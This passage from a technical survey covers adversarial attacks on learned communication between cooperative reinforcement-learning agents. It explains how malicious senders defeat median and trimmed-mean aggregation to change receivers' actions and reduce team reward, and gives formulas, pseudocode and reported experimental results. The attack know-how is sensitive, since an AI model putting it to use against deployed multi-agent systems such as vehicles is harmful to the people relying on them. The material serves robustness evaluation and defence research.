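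Direction matters more as messages get longer. Suppose a message has 50 numbers, as in CommNet's junction task, and the attacker can move the margin up or down by one unit through each of them. Getting all 50 directions right lowers the margin by 50, while picking them at random typically moves it by about 7, because most of the changes cancel. If the clean margin is 25, the attack with the right directions succeeds, but a random choice of extremes succeeds only about once in 6,500 tries. Both shift the aggregate by the same distance if the 50 intervals are equally wide and centred on the clean aggregate.

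Experiments with learned messages show a similar gap. In the vehicle experiments of Tu and colleagues, random noise had no effect on object detection, but optimised messages under the same limit of 0.1 per number were very damaging. When they replaced the mean with a median inside the network that pools the messages, the attack did less damage, but still a considerable amount. With four vehicles, one of them malicious, average precision fell from 87.1 to 67.7 with the median and from 89.9 to 52.3 with the mean.

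Standen and colleagues measured how often an attack changed a reinforcement learning agent's action when each altered message could move by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. In a large traffic simulation, one of their attacks changed the victim's action in 99% of attacked steps when agents shared their raw observations, but in at most 2% when agents had learned to choose among four fixed messages. Neither system pools messages with a median or trimmed mean, and the comparison between them is rough because their messages differ in length and scale. Still, it shows that a limit on distance does not reliably predict how often actions change.

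### Nonlinear policies

Most receiver policies are neural networks, and their margins are not linear. The worst point may then lie inside the box instead of at a corner. Take a single coordinate with reachable interval $[-1, 1]$, a clean aggregate of 0.8 and a margin of

$$g(z) = |z| - 0.5,$$

which a small neural network can compute exactly. The clean margin is 0.3. At both ends of the interval the margin is 0.5, so an attacker who sends only extreme values always fails. Any aggregate strictly between −0.5 and 0.5 changes the action.

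The slope of the margin at 0.8 gives the attacker the right direction, down, but pushing all the way to −1 overshoots. The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoids this by treating the margin as linear near the current point, moving to where the linear version reaches zero, and repeating from there. A final step lengthens the total shift by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. Here the method moves the aggregate to 0.494, where the margin is −0.006. It looks for a short shift but is not guaranteed to find the shortest. An attacker who uses it against an aggregator must also keep each step inside the box.

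Under a trimmed mean, interior targets are harder to hit for an attacker who cannot see the honest messages, because sending extreme values moves the aggregate only to the corners of the reachable region.

Researchers disagree about how nonlinear neural networks are near a given input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and a one-step attack based on this idea made one digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of altered images. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed the exact behaviour of several networks along straight lines between inputs and rejected the assumption of near-linearity. A linear approximation can still produce successful attacks, but it cannot prove that no attack exists.

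Testing a sample of points cannot establish this either. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Along one line of head-on encounters, the network advised a weak left turn, except in a short stretch where it advised a strong left turn. The sampled points missed that stretch. Their method finds every such change on a line, but a box contains infinitely many lines.

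Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) note in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that finding the exact worst case over a whole box is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that output the larger of their input and zero. They instead compute guaranteed lower bounds on each action's value, and allow the box a different half-width in each coordinate. Combining separate bounds for two actions can make an attack look possible when it is not. Suppose the preferred action scores $1 + 2z$, the rival scores $2z$, and $z$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. The preferred action's lowest score is −1 and the rival's highest is 2, but these occur at different values of $z$, and the preferred action scores 1 higher than the rival at every $z$.

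### Several possible actions

With more than two actions, the attacker computes a worst-case margin against each rival action. It can make the receiver drop its preferred action if any of these margins is negative. For linear scores, the attacker applies the formula once per rival.

A lower-ranked action can be easier to promote than the one in second place. If we add a third action to the three-coordinate example, with a clean margin of 0.6 and a weight of 0.1 on each coordinate, the receiver ranks it above the original rival, whose clean margin is 1. But the third action's worst-case margin is $0.6 - 0.1 \times (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.1$, so the attacker cannot make it overtake the preferred action, although it can make the original rival do so.

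Making the receiver choose one particular action is harder, because that action must outscore all the others at the same aggregate. Suppose three actions score 1, $1.5z$ and $2z$ for an aggregate $z$ in $[-1, 1]$. The second beats the first only when $z$ is above 2/3, but the third scores higher there, so the receiver never chooses the second. If the scores are linear, the attacker can check whether a target action is possible by solving a linear programme.

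The number of rival actions also affects which loss the attacker should optimise. The usual untargeted loss, which Standen and colleagues use as a baseline, lowers the probability of the original action. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the first is the original action. One attack could change these to 36%, 32% and 32%, and another to 45%, 46% and 9%. The first attack does better on the untargeted loss, but the original action remains the most likely. Minimising the smallest margin over all rivals selects the second attack, which changes the action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same margin to train agents to keep their actions under attack.

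### Random and continuous actions

Some receivers sample an action from the policy's probabilities instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. For these receivers, any change in the margin changes how often they take each action, even if the same action still scores highest. In the three-coordinate example, using a softmax to turn the two scores into probabilities gives the preferred action a 73% probability without an attack. Very high malicious values raise it to 79%, very low ones reduce it to 67%, and the best-aimed attack reduces it to 21%.

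When the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, almost any shift in the aggregate may change it slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on how much such an action can change, instead of trying to guarantee that it stays the same. One of their attacks searches for the input that changes the action most. This still differs from maximising the shift in the aggregate. If a car's acceleration is $0.1z_1 + z_2 - z_3$, where $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ is the aggregate, moving the aggregate from zero to (3, 1, 1) changes the acceleration by 0.3, while moving it the same distance to (−3, −1, 1) changes the acceleration by 2.3.

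Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with random noise on simulated robots, under the same limit on changes to each number the robot observes. For a humanoid robot with a standard policy, the average reward was 5,271 without an attack, 5,648 with random noise and 1,140 with the attack that maximised the change in action. For a two-legged walker, the reward was 4,620 without an attack, 4,480 with random noise and 4,469 with the same attack, so a large change in the action does not always reduce the reward much.

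An attacker can also set its own threshold, such as making the car brake harder than a chosen limit. The problem then has the same form as before, except that the distance from the limit replaces the action margin.

### When the attack must fail

With a linear margin and a clean aggregate at the centre of the box, no message can make a rival overtake the preferred action if

$$g(z_0) > \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|\, r_i.$$

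If this holds for every rival, the action cannot change. In the three-coordinate example the right-hand side is 2.3, so the attack would fail if the clean margin were above 2.3.

The attack would also fail if the honest messages agreed more closely. Multiplying all the honest values by a factor $t$ multiplies the half-widths by $t$, so the worst-case margin with the median is $1 - 2.3t$, which is positive when $t$ is below about 0.43. With the trimmed mean, the margin is $1 - 1.5t$, which is positive when $t$ is below two-thirds. Moving only the outer values of ±5 and ±2 closer to the middle ones would make the trimmed mean safer but not the median.

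The size of the margin matters only relative to the weights. Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger, but it also makes every weight ten times larger, so the same messages still change the action. A receiver is also safe if its weights are close to zero in every coordinate where honest agents disagree, but it then makes little use of information that only its teammates have.

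## How is the message computed when the median layer gives almost no gradient?

A white-box attacker usually looks for a harmful message by gradient descent. It starts from some message and backpropagates through the receiver policy and then the aggregator to compute the derivative of the action margin with respect to each number in the message. It then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeats. A median or trimmed mean makes many of these derivatives zero, so an attack written for ordinary networks can stall even though a harmful message exists.

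### Where the gradient goes

Suppose one malicious sender transmits $v$ in some coordinate and the aggregate there is $z$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial v}.$$

For the median of an odd number of messages, $\partial z/\partial v$ is 1 when $v$ is the middle value and 0 otherwise. For a trimmed mean, it is $1/(n-2b)$ when $v$ is kept and 0 when it is trimmed.

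The machine-learning library PyTorch follows the same rule. In the forum thread *Backward function of median*, a user took the median of −0.8903, 1.3827, 0.8102 and 0.2972. PyTorch returned 0.2972, the lower of the two middle values, and gave the four numbers gradients of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The documentation for *torch.median* refers users who want the midpoint of the two middle values to a different function. The midpoint has a derivative of 1/2 with respect to each middle value.

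An attacker can still change the median when its derivative is zero. With honest values 1, 2, 4 and 9, a malicious value of 20 gives a median of 4, and moving it to 19.9 or 20.1 changes nothing. Lowering it to 3 would bring the median to 3. The derivative describes only changes that keep the values in the same order. Ranks change in jumps, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (2020) describes their derivatives as "null or undefined".

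In the three-coordinate example of the previous section, the margin is $1 + 0.1z_1 + z_2 - z_3$. An attack starting from (100, 100, 100) produces the aggregate (3, 1, 1) and a margin of 1.3. All three derivatives of the margin are zero there, so the attack never moves. At (0, 0, 0), the derivatives are 0.1, 1 and −1. An attack starting there can take one step of 0.5 in each coordinate to (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.05 and the action changes. A tester who tried only the first starting point would wrongly conclude that the receiver is safe.

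Many attacks start from the original message of the sender they control. If the senders are statistically interchangeable, that message supplies the median in about one of every $n$ coordinates. With nine messages of 50 numbers each, the attack can then move only about 6 numbers. With a trimmed mean and $b=2$, it can move about 28, each with a derivative of 1/5. A coordinate may also overshoot the neighbouring honest value, after which its derivative is zero and the attack cannot bring it back.

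A gradient step can also fail to move the median when several malicious messages carry the same value. Suppose the honest values are 1, 2 and 4 and two attackers both send 3. If the software passes the gradient to only one copy, raising that copy to 3.5 leaves the median at 3. Treating the copies as a single variable solves this, because the median's derivative with respect to the shared value is 1 throughout the reachable interval.

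### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design leaves an attacker without useful gradients. They examined nine defences for image classifiers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Their category of "shattered" gradients includes operations that are differentiable but whose gradients do not lead to a strong attack. The median fits that description, although designers choose it because it bounds the aggregate under any attack. A stalled attack creates a false impression of how well the receiver's action withstands aggregates within that bound.

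*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks described as adaptive. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, is a closer relative of the median. It keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each network layer and sets the rest to zero. The published accuracy under attack was 50% for the version also trained on attacked images. Ordinary gradient descent succeeded only by chance because tiny changes to the input made the loss jump. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

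Averaging over random perturbations helps against k-Winners-Take-All because it smooths out the jagged output. It does not carry over directly to a median, which has no jumps but has wide flat stretches. If the malicious value is 20, the nearest honest value is 9 and the perturbations have a size of about 1, every sample still gives a derivative of zero.

### Optimising the aggregate

An attacker who knows the honest messages can leave the aggregator out of the optimisation. The attacker computes the reachable box, searches inside it for an aggregate that changes the action, and then works out which messages produce that aggregate. The search can use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a gradient step and, if the step lands outside the box, moves the point back inside.

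```
sort the honest values in each coordinate; compute L and U
for each rival action and each restart:
    z = a random point in the box
    repeat K times:
        G = gradient of the margin g at z
        z = z - step * (U - L) * sign(G)
        clip z to [L, U]
        keep z if its margin is the lowest so far
invert the aggregator at the best z to get the messages
run the real aggregator and receiver policy on them
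```

Sorting happens once per time step and takes on the order of $d\,h\log h$ operations. Each pass through the inner loop requires one forward and one backward pass through the receiver policy, plus $d$ operations for clipping. To invert the median of an odd number of values, the attacker copies the target $f$ times. Inverting a trimmed mean takes on the order of $dh$ operations if the attacker keeps running sums of the honest values. Standen and colleagues used 20 steps per attack on systems without a robust aggregator. The same number here would require 20 forward and backward passes for each rival and restart.

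Athalye and colleagues used a similar change of variables against defences that first transform the input. They searched only among inputs that the transformation leaves unchanged, so they did not have to differentiate through it. The median of an odd number of messages likewise returns $z$ unchanged when the attacker sends a $z$ inside the box.

The code scales each step by the width of the interval, so that narrow and wide coordinates need the same number of steps. If the margin is linear, a step size of 1 reaches the best corner in one move from any starting point. If the margin is nonlinear, a step this large can fail. In the $|z| - 0.5$ example from the previous section, a step size of 1 jumps back and forth between the two ends of the interval. A step size of 0.1 goes from the clean aggregate, 0.8, to 0.6 and then to 0.4, which changes the action.

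This method removes the flat regions that the aggregator causes, but the receiver policy may have its own. Suppose the margin is $0.5 - 2\max(0, z - 0.5)$ for $z$ in $[-1, 1]$. It is flat over three quarters of the interval, so an attack that starts at zero does not move. A random start lands on the slope with probability 1/4, so at least one of ten random starts lands there with probability 94%.

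The loss function can also produce zero gradients. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), neural networks trained on voting data were so confident that their gradients were rounded to zero, which made the networks look more robust than they were. A modified loss solved the problem. An attacker can largely avoid it by minimising the margin between raw action scores instead of the logarithm of a probability.

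### Choosing where to start

Someone who applies an existing attack library directly to the messages can get much better results by starting each coordinate of the malicious message in the middle of the honest values. Copying a teammate's whole message is not enough, because its values will be near the middle in some coordinates and near the edge in others. Clipping every coordinate to its reachable interval after each step prevents the overshooting described above.

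Restarts help only if they begin where there is a gradient to follow. An attack that restarts from random extreme messages only tests one random corner of the box each time. In the earlier example with 50 equally important coordinates, this succeeded about once in 6,500 restarts.

### Smooth substitutes

If the attacker cannot invert the aggregator, it can keep the real aggregator in the forward pass and substitute a smooth function when computing gradients. This can happen, for example, when the attacker does not know the honest messages or when the agents exchange messages several times. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They found that using the smooth function in both passes was either useless or many times less effective than this method, because the attack then solves a slightly different problem.

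Prillo and Eisenschlos (2020), in *SoftSort*, give a simple smooth version of sorting. It replaces the $r$-th value in the sorted list with a weighted average of all the values, and the weights shrink with distance from the true $r$-th value. For a median $m$ this gives

$$s = \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-|x_j - m|/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-|x_k - m|/\tau}}.$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, $s$ approaches the exact median, and as $\tau$ grows, $s$ approaches the plain mean. Averaging the smooth versions of ranks $b+1$ to $n-b$ gives a smooth trimmed mean.

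A smooth median does not rescue an attack that starts from extreme values. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, show for a related smooth rule that the weight of a distant minority falls to zero as it moves away, and it falls exponentially. The direction of the gradient can also be wrong. Differentiating the formula above for a malicious value $v$ above the median gives

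$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial v} = w_v\left(1 - \frac{v - s}{\tau}\right),$$

which is negative whenever $v$ exceeds $s$ by more than $\tau$. Raising an outlier reduces its weight so much that the average falls. With honest values 1, 2, 4 and 9, a malicious value of 20 and $\tau = 10$, the derivative is about −0.03. An attacker who wants a lower aggregate would then raise $v$ further, when it should bring it down. With $\tau = 20$, the derivative is about +0.03 and the attacker moves the right way.

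The plain mean, despite being a crude substitute, never has this problem. Its derivative is always $1/n$, and a median or trimmed mean never falls when one of its inputs rises, so the direction is always right. Starting from 20 with steps of 0.5, the attack needs 33 steps to get below 4, after which the real median begins to move. The procedure for any of these substitutes is the same:

```
u = the middle of the honest values in each coordinate
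repeat K times:
    z = real aggregate of the honest messages and f copies of u
    keep u if g(z) is the lowest margin so far
    G = gradient of the margin g at z
    D = derivative of the smooth aggregate with respect to u
    u = u - step * sign(D * G)
    clip u to the range of the honest values
```

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the receiver policy, plus the computation for the smooth rule. The formula above takes on the order of $dn$ operations. NeuralSort, a popular alternative, compares every pair of values and takes on the order of $dn^2$. In *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) timed several methods for sorting 4,096 values on a consumer graphics card, including the backward pass. SoftSort took 16 milliseconds and NeuralSort took 37. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann found a soft-sorted median too slow for repeated use in graph networks,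 but it would add little time for a team that pools a dozen messages.

Paulus and colleagues also warn against a common programming error, which is to substitute smooth gradients separately for two functions that the program then multiplies. The actual value of each function still scales the gradient of the other, so a value of zero removes that gradient. Code that computes a trimmed mean by multiplying the messages by a mask of zeros and ones is open to this error. The attacker should therefore substitute a single smooth gradient for the whole aggregator.

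Neither real nor substitute gradients always give the stronger attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested image classifiers that compress each picture before classifying it. One compression model resisted attacks that used its own gradients well, but failed against attacks that used substitute gradients or none. For another model, attacks that used its own gradients were the strongest or a close second, except in some tests with large perturbations. An attack may need substitute gradients even when the defence is smooth by design. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) had to alter a soft median's distance term to get a gradient for every connection the attack might change.

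### Searching without gradients

When messages are short, the attacker can try every corner of the box. Each corner takes one forward pass, so this is practical with ten coordinates (1,024 corners) but infeasible with the 50 of CommNet's junction task. A faster method starts at any corner, flips one coordinate at a time, and keeps each flip that lowers the margin. For a linear margin, one round of 50 flips finds the best corner. Neither method finds a harmful aggregate in the interior of the box, as in the $|z| - 0.5$ example.

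Random search covers the interior but becomes inefficient as messages get longer. Evolution strategies make better use of random samples by combining them into an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat G = \frac{1}{2M\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bigl[g(z+\sigma\epsilon_k) - g(z-\sigma\epsilon_k)\bigr]\,\epsilon_k.$$

Here each $\epsilon_k$ is a vector drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets how far the samples spread. One estimate requires $2M$ forward passes, compared with a single backward pass for an exact gradient. The method is worth using when the receiver policy contains rounding or other steps that give no gradient. If each message must be one of a few symbols, the attacker can test every combination instead of estimating a gradient. For example, two malicious senders with four symbols each have only 16 combinations.

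These methods should search over aggregates rather than messages, because all the messages near (100, 100, 100) produce the same aggregate. Comparing their margins is therefore as uninformative as computing a gradient there.

Results on image classifiers support combining gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. According to the literature review in *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein ran a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured lower robustness than the original papers reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

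### When the honest messages are unknown

An attacker who must send before hearing the others cannot compute the box. It can instead collect $M$ plausible sets of honest messages $x^{(k)}$, with matching receiver observations $o^{(k)}$, and look for a message $u$ that works well on average:

$$\min_u \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} g\bigl(\operatorname{agg}(x^{(k)}, u),\, o^{(k)}\bigr).$$

This is a form of Expectation over Transformation, a technique that Athalye and colleagues use against defences with random components. Each gradient step takes $M$ times as much computation as before, although a graphics processor can process the samples in parallel.

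The averaging also smooths the median. The derivative of the average aggregate with respect to $v$ is the share of samples in which $v$ is the middle value. If there are two honest messages whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the derivative is 0.5 at $v = 0$ and 0.095 at $v = 0.9$. It is still zero beyond 1, so the starting value of $v$ matters here too.

When the attacker is uncertain about the honest values, the best message may not be an extreme one. For example, suppose the margin is again $|z| - 0.5$, the aggregate is a median of three messages, and the honest values are either −1 and 1 or 0.4 and 2. Sending 0 produces aggregates of 0 and 0.4, which both change the action. A very low value works only in the second case, and a very high value works in neither. With a trimmed mean, the attacker also needs to know the sum $S$ of the surviving honest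 values, and an error in $S$ shifts the aggregate by that error divided by $n-2b$. In the earlier example with $n=5$ and $b=1$, the attacker sent 7.5 to obtain 4.5 because $S$ was 6. If $S$ had been 7.5, the aggregate would have been 5.

A message with a lower average margin can change the action in fewer samples. Suppose one message gives margins of −5, 1 and 1 in three samples and another gives −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1. The first has the lower average but changes the action only once, while the second changes it twice. If every margin below −0.2 is counted as −0.2, the attacker prefers the second message. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for a single attack that must change many predictions. The usual loss directed much of the attack at predictions that were already wrong. With one simple attack on an undefended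 network, a loss that ignored those predictions reduced accuracy by twice as much. The same correction is needed when a broadcast attack targets several receivers.

The quality of the samples also matters. Fang and colleagues' less informed attackers estimated the range of the honest values from the mean and standard deviation of the updates on the devices they controlled. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) describes the alternative, full knowledge of the honest updates, as "a strong and impractical assumption". But in a team of agents, a captured agent's own messages may be a poor guide to its teammates' messages, because its teammates see different things. An attacker with the trained policies and a simulator can generate more realistic samples by running the team, and can favour runs that match what the captured agent currently observes. It should measure success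 on samples that it did not use in the optimisation.

### Several rounds of communication

When agents exchange messages more than once before acting, the box in the second round depends on what the attacker sent in the first.

In an example with one malicious agent and three honest ones, the honest agents A, B and the victim hold the values 0, 1 and 2. In each round, every agent adopts the median of the three messages it receives from the others. After one round, the attacker can bring the victim's aggregate anywhere between 0 and 1. With two rounds, it can first broadcast a very high value, so that both A and B adopt 2. The victim's second aggregate is then 2, whatever the attacker sends next. If the attacker first broadcasts a very low value instead, A adopts 1 and B adopts 0, and the second aggregate can again be anywhere between 0 and 1. The second round therefore doubles the attacker's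 range to 0 through 2, which cannot be seen from any single inversion.

The attacker can search over its earlier messages in an outer loop. For each candidate, it simulates the honest agents' replies, then solves the last round by optimising the aggregate and inverting the aggregator to find what to send. Alternatively, it can replace every aggregator with a smooth substitute and optimise the messages of all rounds together. Each optimisation step then requires a forward and backward pass through every agent's network in every round. Both approaches require knowing, or estimating well, the internal states of all the honest agents, not just the victim's.

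Gradients can also vanish or explode in long chains of computation, even without a median. Athalye and colleagues list both problems as a typical result of feeding a network's output back into it several times. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) traces weak attacks on autoencoders to layers that almost erase signals in some directions. An attack through several rounds may therefore fail because of the median or because the gradient is lost or distorted elsewhere in the chain.

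### Checking the optimiser

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and many researchers have since treated their absence as proof that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list does not cover every case. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer six automatic indicators with the same caveat. Several of these checks apply to a median or trimmed mean, some only after changes:

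- The tester should count the coordinates with a non-zero derivative at the start. Pintor and colleagues raise an alarm when the whole gradient is zero, but one working coordinate out of 50 is enough to avoid that alarm.
- The gradient should agree with measured changes in the margin. *DRIFT* (2025) makes this comparison with steps between 0.0001 and 0.01. On a flat stretch both figures are zero and agree perfectly, so the tester also needs steps as wide as the range of the honest values.
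- A margin that is still falling at the end means that the attack needs more steps. A margin that never changes means that it never started. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recommends reading such curves together with other measurements, such as the number of steps before the attack succeeds.
- The attack should return the best message it found. Pintor and colleagues discovered that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last one, even if an earlier one had worked.
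- If a message succeeds against the smooth substitute but not against the real aggregator, the substitute is too inaccurate.
- Neither random search nor a one-step attack should do better than the full attack.
- With $n$ fixed, taking over more senders should never make the best attack weaker, because a captured sender can always transmit its original message.

An attack on an image classifier should always succeed when the attacker can change the image without limit, so failure points to a bad optimiser. This standard check is misleading for median and trimmed-mean aggregation, because a minority of malicious messages, however large, can't move the aggregate outside the box spanned by the honest messages. The attack can therefore fail even with a good optimiser. A better check gives the attacker a majority of the messages. The attacker can then produce any aggregate and should succeed whenever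 some aggregate changes the action.

The most direct check is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) modifies a classifier so that a successful attack is guaranteed to exist near every test input. One published attack succeeded only 4% of the time, but it succeeded every time after corrections that included raising the number of steps from 20 to 75. For a median or trimmed mean, the tester can temporarily replace the receiver policy with a linear one, for which the formula in the previous section gives the exact worst case. In the three-coordinate example, the worst case is −1.3, but an attack that starts from (100, 100, 100) returns 1.3.

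## When does a changed action cost the team reward?

An attack that makes a car brake on an empty road delays it by a second or two, but one that makes it drive on while another car is crossing causes a collision. To harm the team, the attacker has to choose which action to induce and when.

### What one wrong action costs

Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the team's expected total reward if the receiver takes action $a$ in state $s$ and all agents follow their trained policies from then on. Inducing $a$ instead of the preferred action $a^*$ lowers this reward by $Q^\pi(s,a^*) - Q^\pi(s,a)$. The difference is close to zero if $a$ works almost as well or if teammates can make up for the mistake. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents in a combat game behaved chaotically under an attack that only suppressed their best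 action, but some of the actions they took instead still worked.

Receivers trained by Q-learning use estimates of expected return as their scores, so the clean action margin also estimates how much return the team would lose if the action changed. The rival with the smallest margin is usually the easiest to promote, and promoting it does the least harm. If the scores in the three-coordinate example are such estimates, the successful attack there reduces the team's expected return by about 1. With a linear margin, a narrow box lets the attacker promote only rivals with a small clean margin, so it also limits the estimated loss from each changed action. Other receivers have scores that express only a preference among actions, so their margins don't indicate how much reward a change would lose.

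Small costs can add up over an episode. If the attack affects one receiver, a standard identity gives the total loss:

$$J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{attacked}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(Q^\pi(s_t,a^*_t) - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $a_t$ is the action the receiver takes under attack, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The average is over the states the team reaches under attack, so each action the attacker induces also determines what the attacker can do next.

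Suppose a receiver chooses between two routes. Route B always gives a reward of 6. Route A leads to a second choice, where the right action gives 10 and the wrong one gives 0. Without an attack, the receiver takes route A and gets 10. An attacker who changes every action it can will send the receiver down route B, where it still gets 6. An attacker who changes only the second choice reduces the reward to 0.

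### Three objectives

The simplest objective, the untargeted loss, only makes the receiver's current action less likely. In the route example, it leads to the harmless diversion.

The attacker can instead push the receiver towards the action that the receiver scores lowest. This rules out replacements that are nearly as good as the original, but it relies on the receiver's estimates, which assume that the team will behave normally afterwards even though the attack may continue. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that networks trained to predict a team's reward predict it poorly when an agent misbehaves, because training assumed that every agent would choose its best action. Targeting the lowest-scored action also fails in the route example, because route B has the lower score.

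An attacker can avoid relying on these estimates by learning from the team's actual reward. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat the agent as part of the attacker's environment, which they can do because the agent's policy is frozen. The attacker then has an ordinary decision problem, in which its action is the altered observation and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The optimal solution is the most damaging attack possible within the permitted alterations.

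Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must cross a grid to reach a target while avoiding traps. The attacker could shift the agent's observed position to a neighbouring cell. The learned attack repeatedly sent the agent into a trap, even though its policy was an exact table rather than a neural network. On two simulated robots, a strong earlier attack left the agent with less than a tenth of its normal reward, typically by making it stop. The learned attack made the robots move backwards and earn negative rewards.

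The same reasoning applies to messages. The attacker can treat the aggregator, the receiver and the rest of the team as one environment, provided that their policies are fixed and it can see the full state. It needs no derivatives, so the near-zero gradient of a median layer does not stop it, although it should still search over aggregates. The problem is harder for an attacker that sees less, such as the malicious agents of Xue and colleagues. These agents use their own past observations and actions, the messages they receive and the message they would normally send to choose each altered message. They learn to minimise the team's total reward, with a penalty for straying far from the original message, and otherwise act as usual.

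Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, prove that neither of the two simpler objectives always finds the worst attack, using decision problems much like the route example. They also compared the objectives on single agents playing Atari games, where an attack could change each pixel by at most 0.0002 to 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rewards for three of the games were:

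| Game | No attack | Best action less likely | Lowest-scored action | Learned directly | Learned in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |

Aiming for the lowest-scored action worked better than the other simple objective in RoadRunner but worse in Pong and Freeway. Learning the altered image directly is optimal in theory but achieved almost nothing. The attacker must choose a value for every pixel, and it did not find a good attack within the training allowed.

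### Learning the target and then inducing it

In a two-stage attack, the attacker uses reinforcement learning to choose a target action, then a gradient method to compute the input that induces it. This makes the learning problem much smaller, because the attacker learns to choose among a few actions instead of all possible inputs. In CommNet's junction task, the attacker would choose between two actions instead of choosing 50 numbers for each malicious message.

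Lin and colleagues used this method on a team of five units in the video game StarCraft II, altering what one unit, the victim, observed. They first controlled the victim's actions directly to see how much harm it could do. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 11.10 when the victim acted at random, to 10.52 when it took its lowest-scored action, and to 9.39 when it followed a learned policy. The victim's behaviour differed more than the rewards did. When it took its lowest-scored actions, it walked away and hid, surviving after its team lost. Under the learned policy, it hid until its team was nearly beaten and then walked towards the enemy to be killed.

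Inducing these actions through altered observations was harder. The team won 28.7% of games under a one-step untargeted attack, compared with 3.4% when the victim acted at random. Under a targeted attack at its smallest step size, the team won 2% of games when the attacker aimed for the lowest-scored action, but 83% when the attacker aimed for the learned target, which it could not reliably induce.

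Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the learning stage, equal to a constant times the squared gap between the target action's score and the top score. With this penalty and an adjustable step size, altering observations reduced the reward by 10.62, almost as much as direct control of the victim (10.65). The score gap is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though, because the lowest-scored action always has the largest gap but was the better target at the smallest step size.

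Sun and colleagues handle unreachable targets differently. Their "director" learns which action to aim for while an "actor" carries out the attack, so the director finds out which targets fail. For a median or trimmed mean, the actor would search the reachable box:

```
at each time step:
    director picks a target action a
    actor searches the box for the z that maximises
        Q(o, z, a) - highest score among the other actions
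    invert the aggregator at z and send the messages
    receiver acts
    director receives the team's reward with its sign reversed
```

They prove that the best possible director, paired with an exact actor, produces the most damaging attack on a receiver that always takes its top-scoring action. The proof requires only that the actor can induce any action that some permitted input would induce, so it also applies to a reachable box if the aggregate affects only the receiver's current action. This condition fails when the receiver remembers earlier messages or passes information to teammates. Two aggregates that lead to the same action may then have different later consequences, and a director that chooses only actions cannot choose between them.

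Two-stage attacks can also learn which agent to attack. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a policy that picks a victim and a target action at every step. In a StarCraft battle with eight units, their attack reduced the reward from 20 to 9.57, while Lin and colleagues' method, which uses a fixed victim, reduced it to 14.56. In the two battles with the most units, attacking every agent at once did slightly more damage than attacking one well-chosen agent.

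These experiments altered observations rather than messages. Similar attacks on messages may do less harm, because a receiver can partly check a misleading aggregate against its own observations, whereas an agent whose observations are altered may have no other source of information.

### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

Learning an attack takes a lot of computation, and the result works only on the system it was trained against. Standen and colleagues tried to obtain similar damage from gradients alone. They attacked messages in five simulated environments:

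| Environment | Agents | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3 | find and reach a place on a grid | $0.05(k^2+k-3)/3$ with $k$ agents there |
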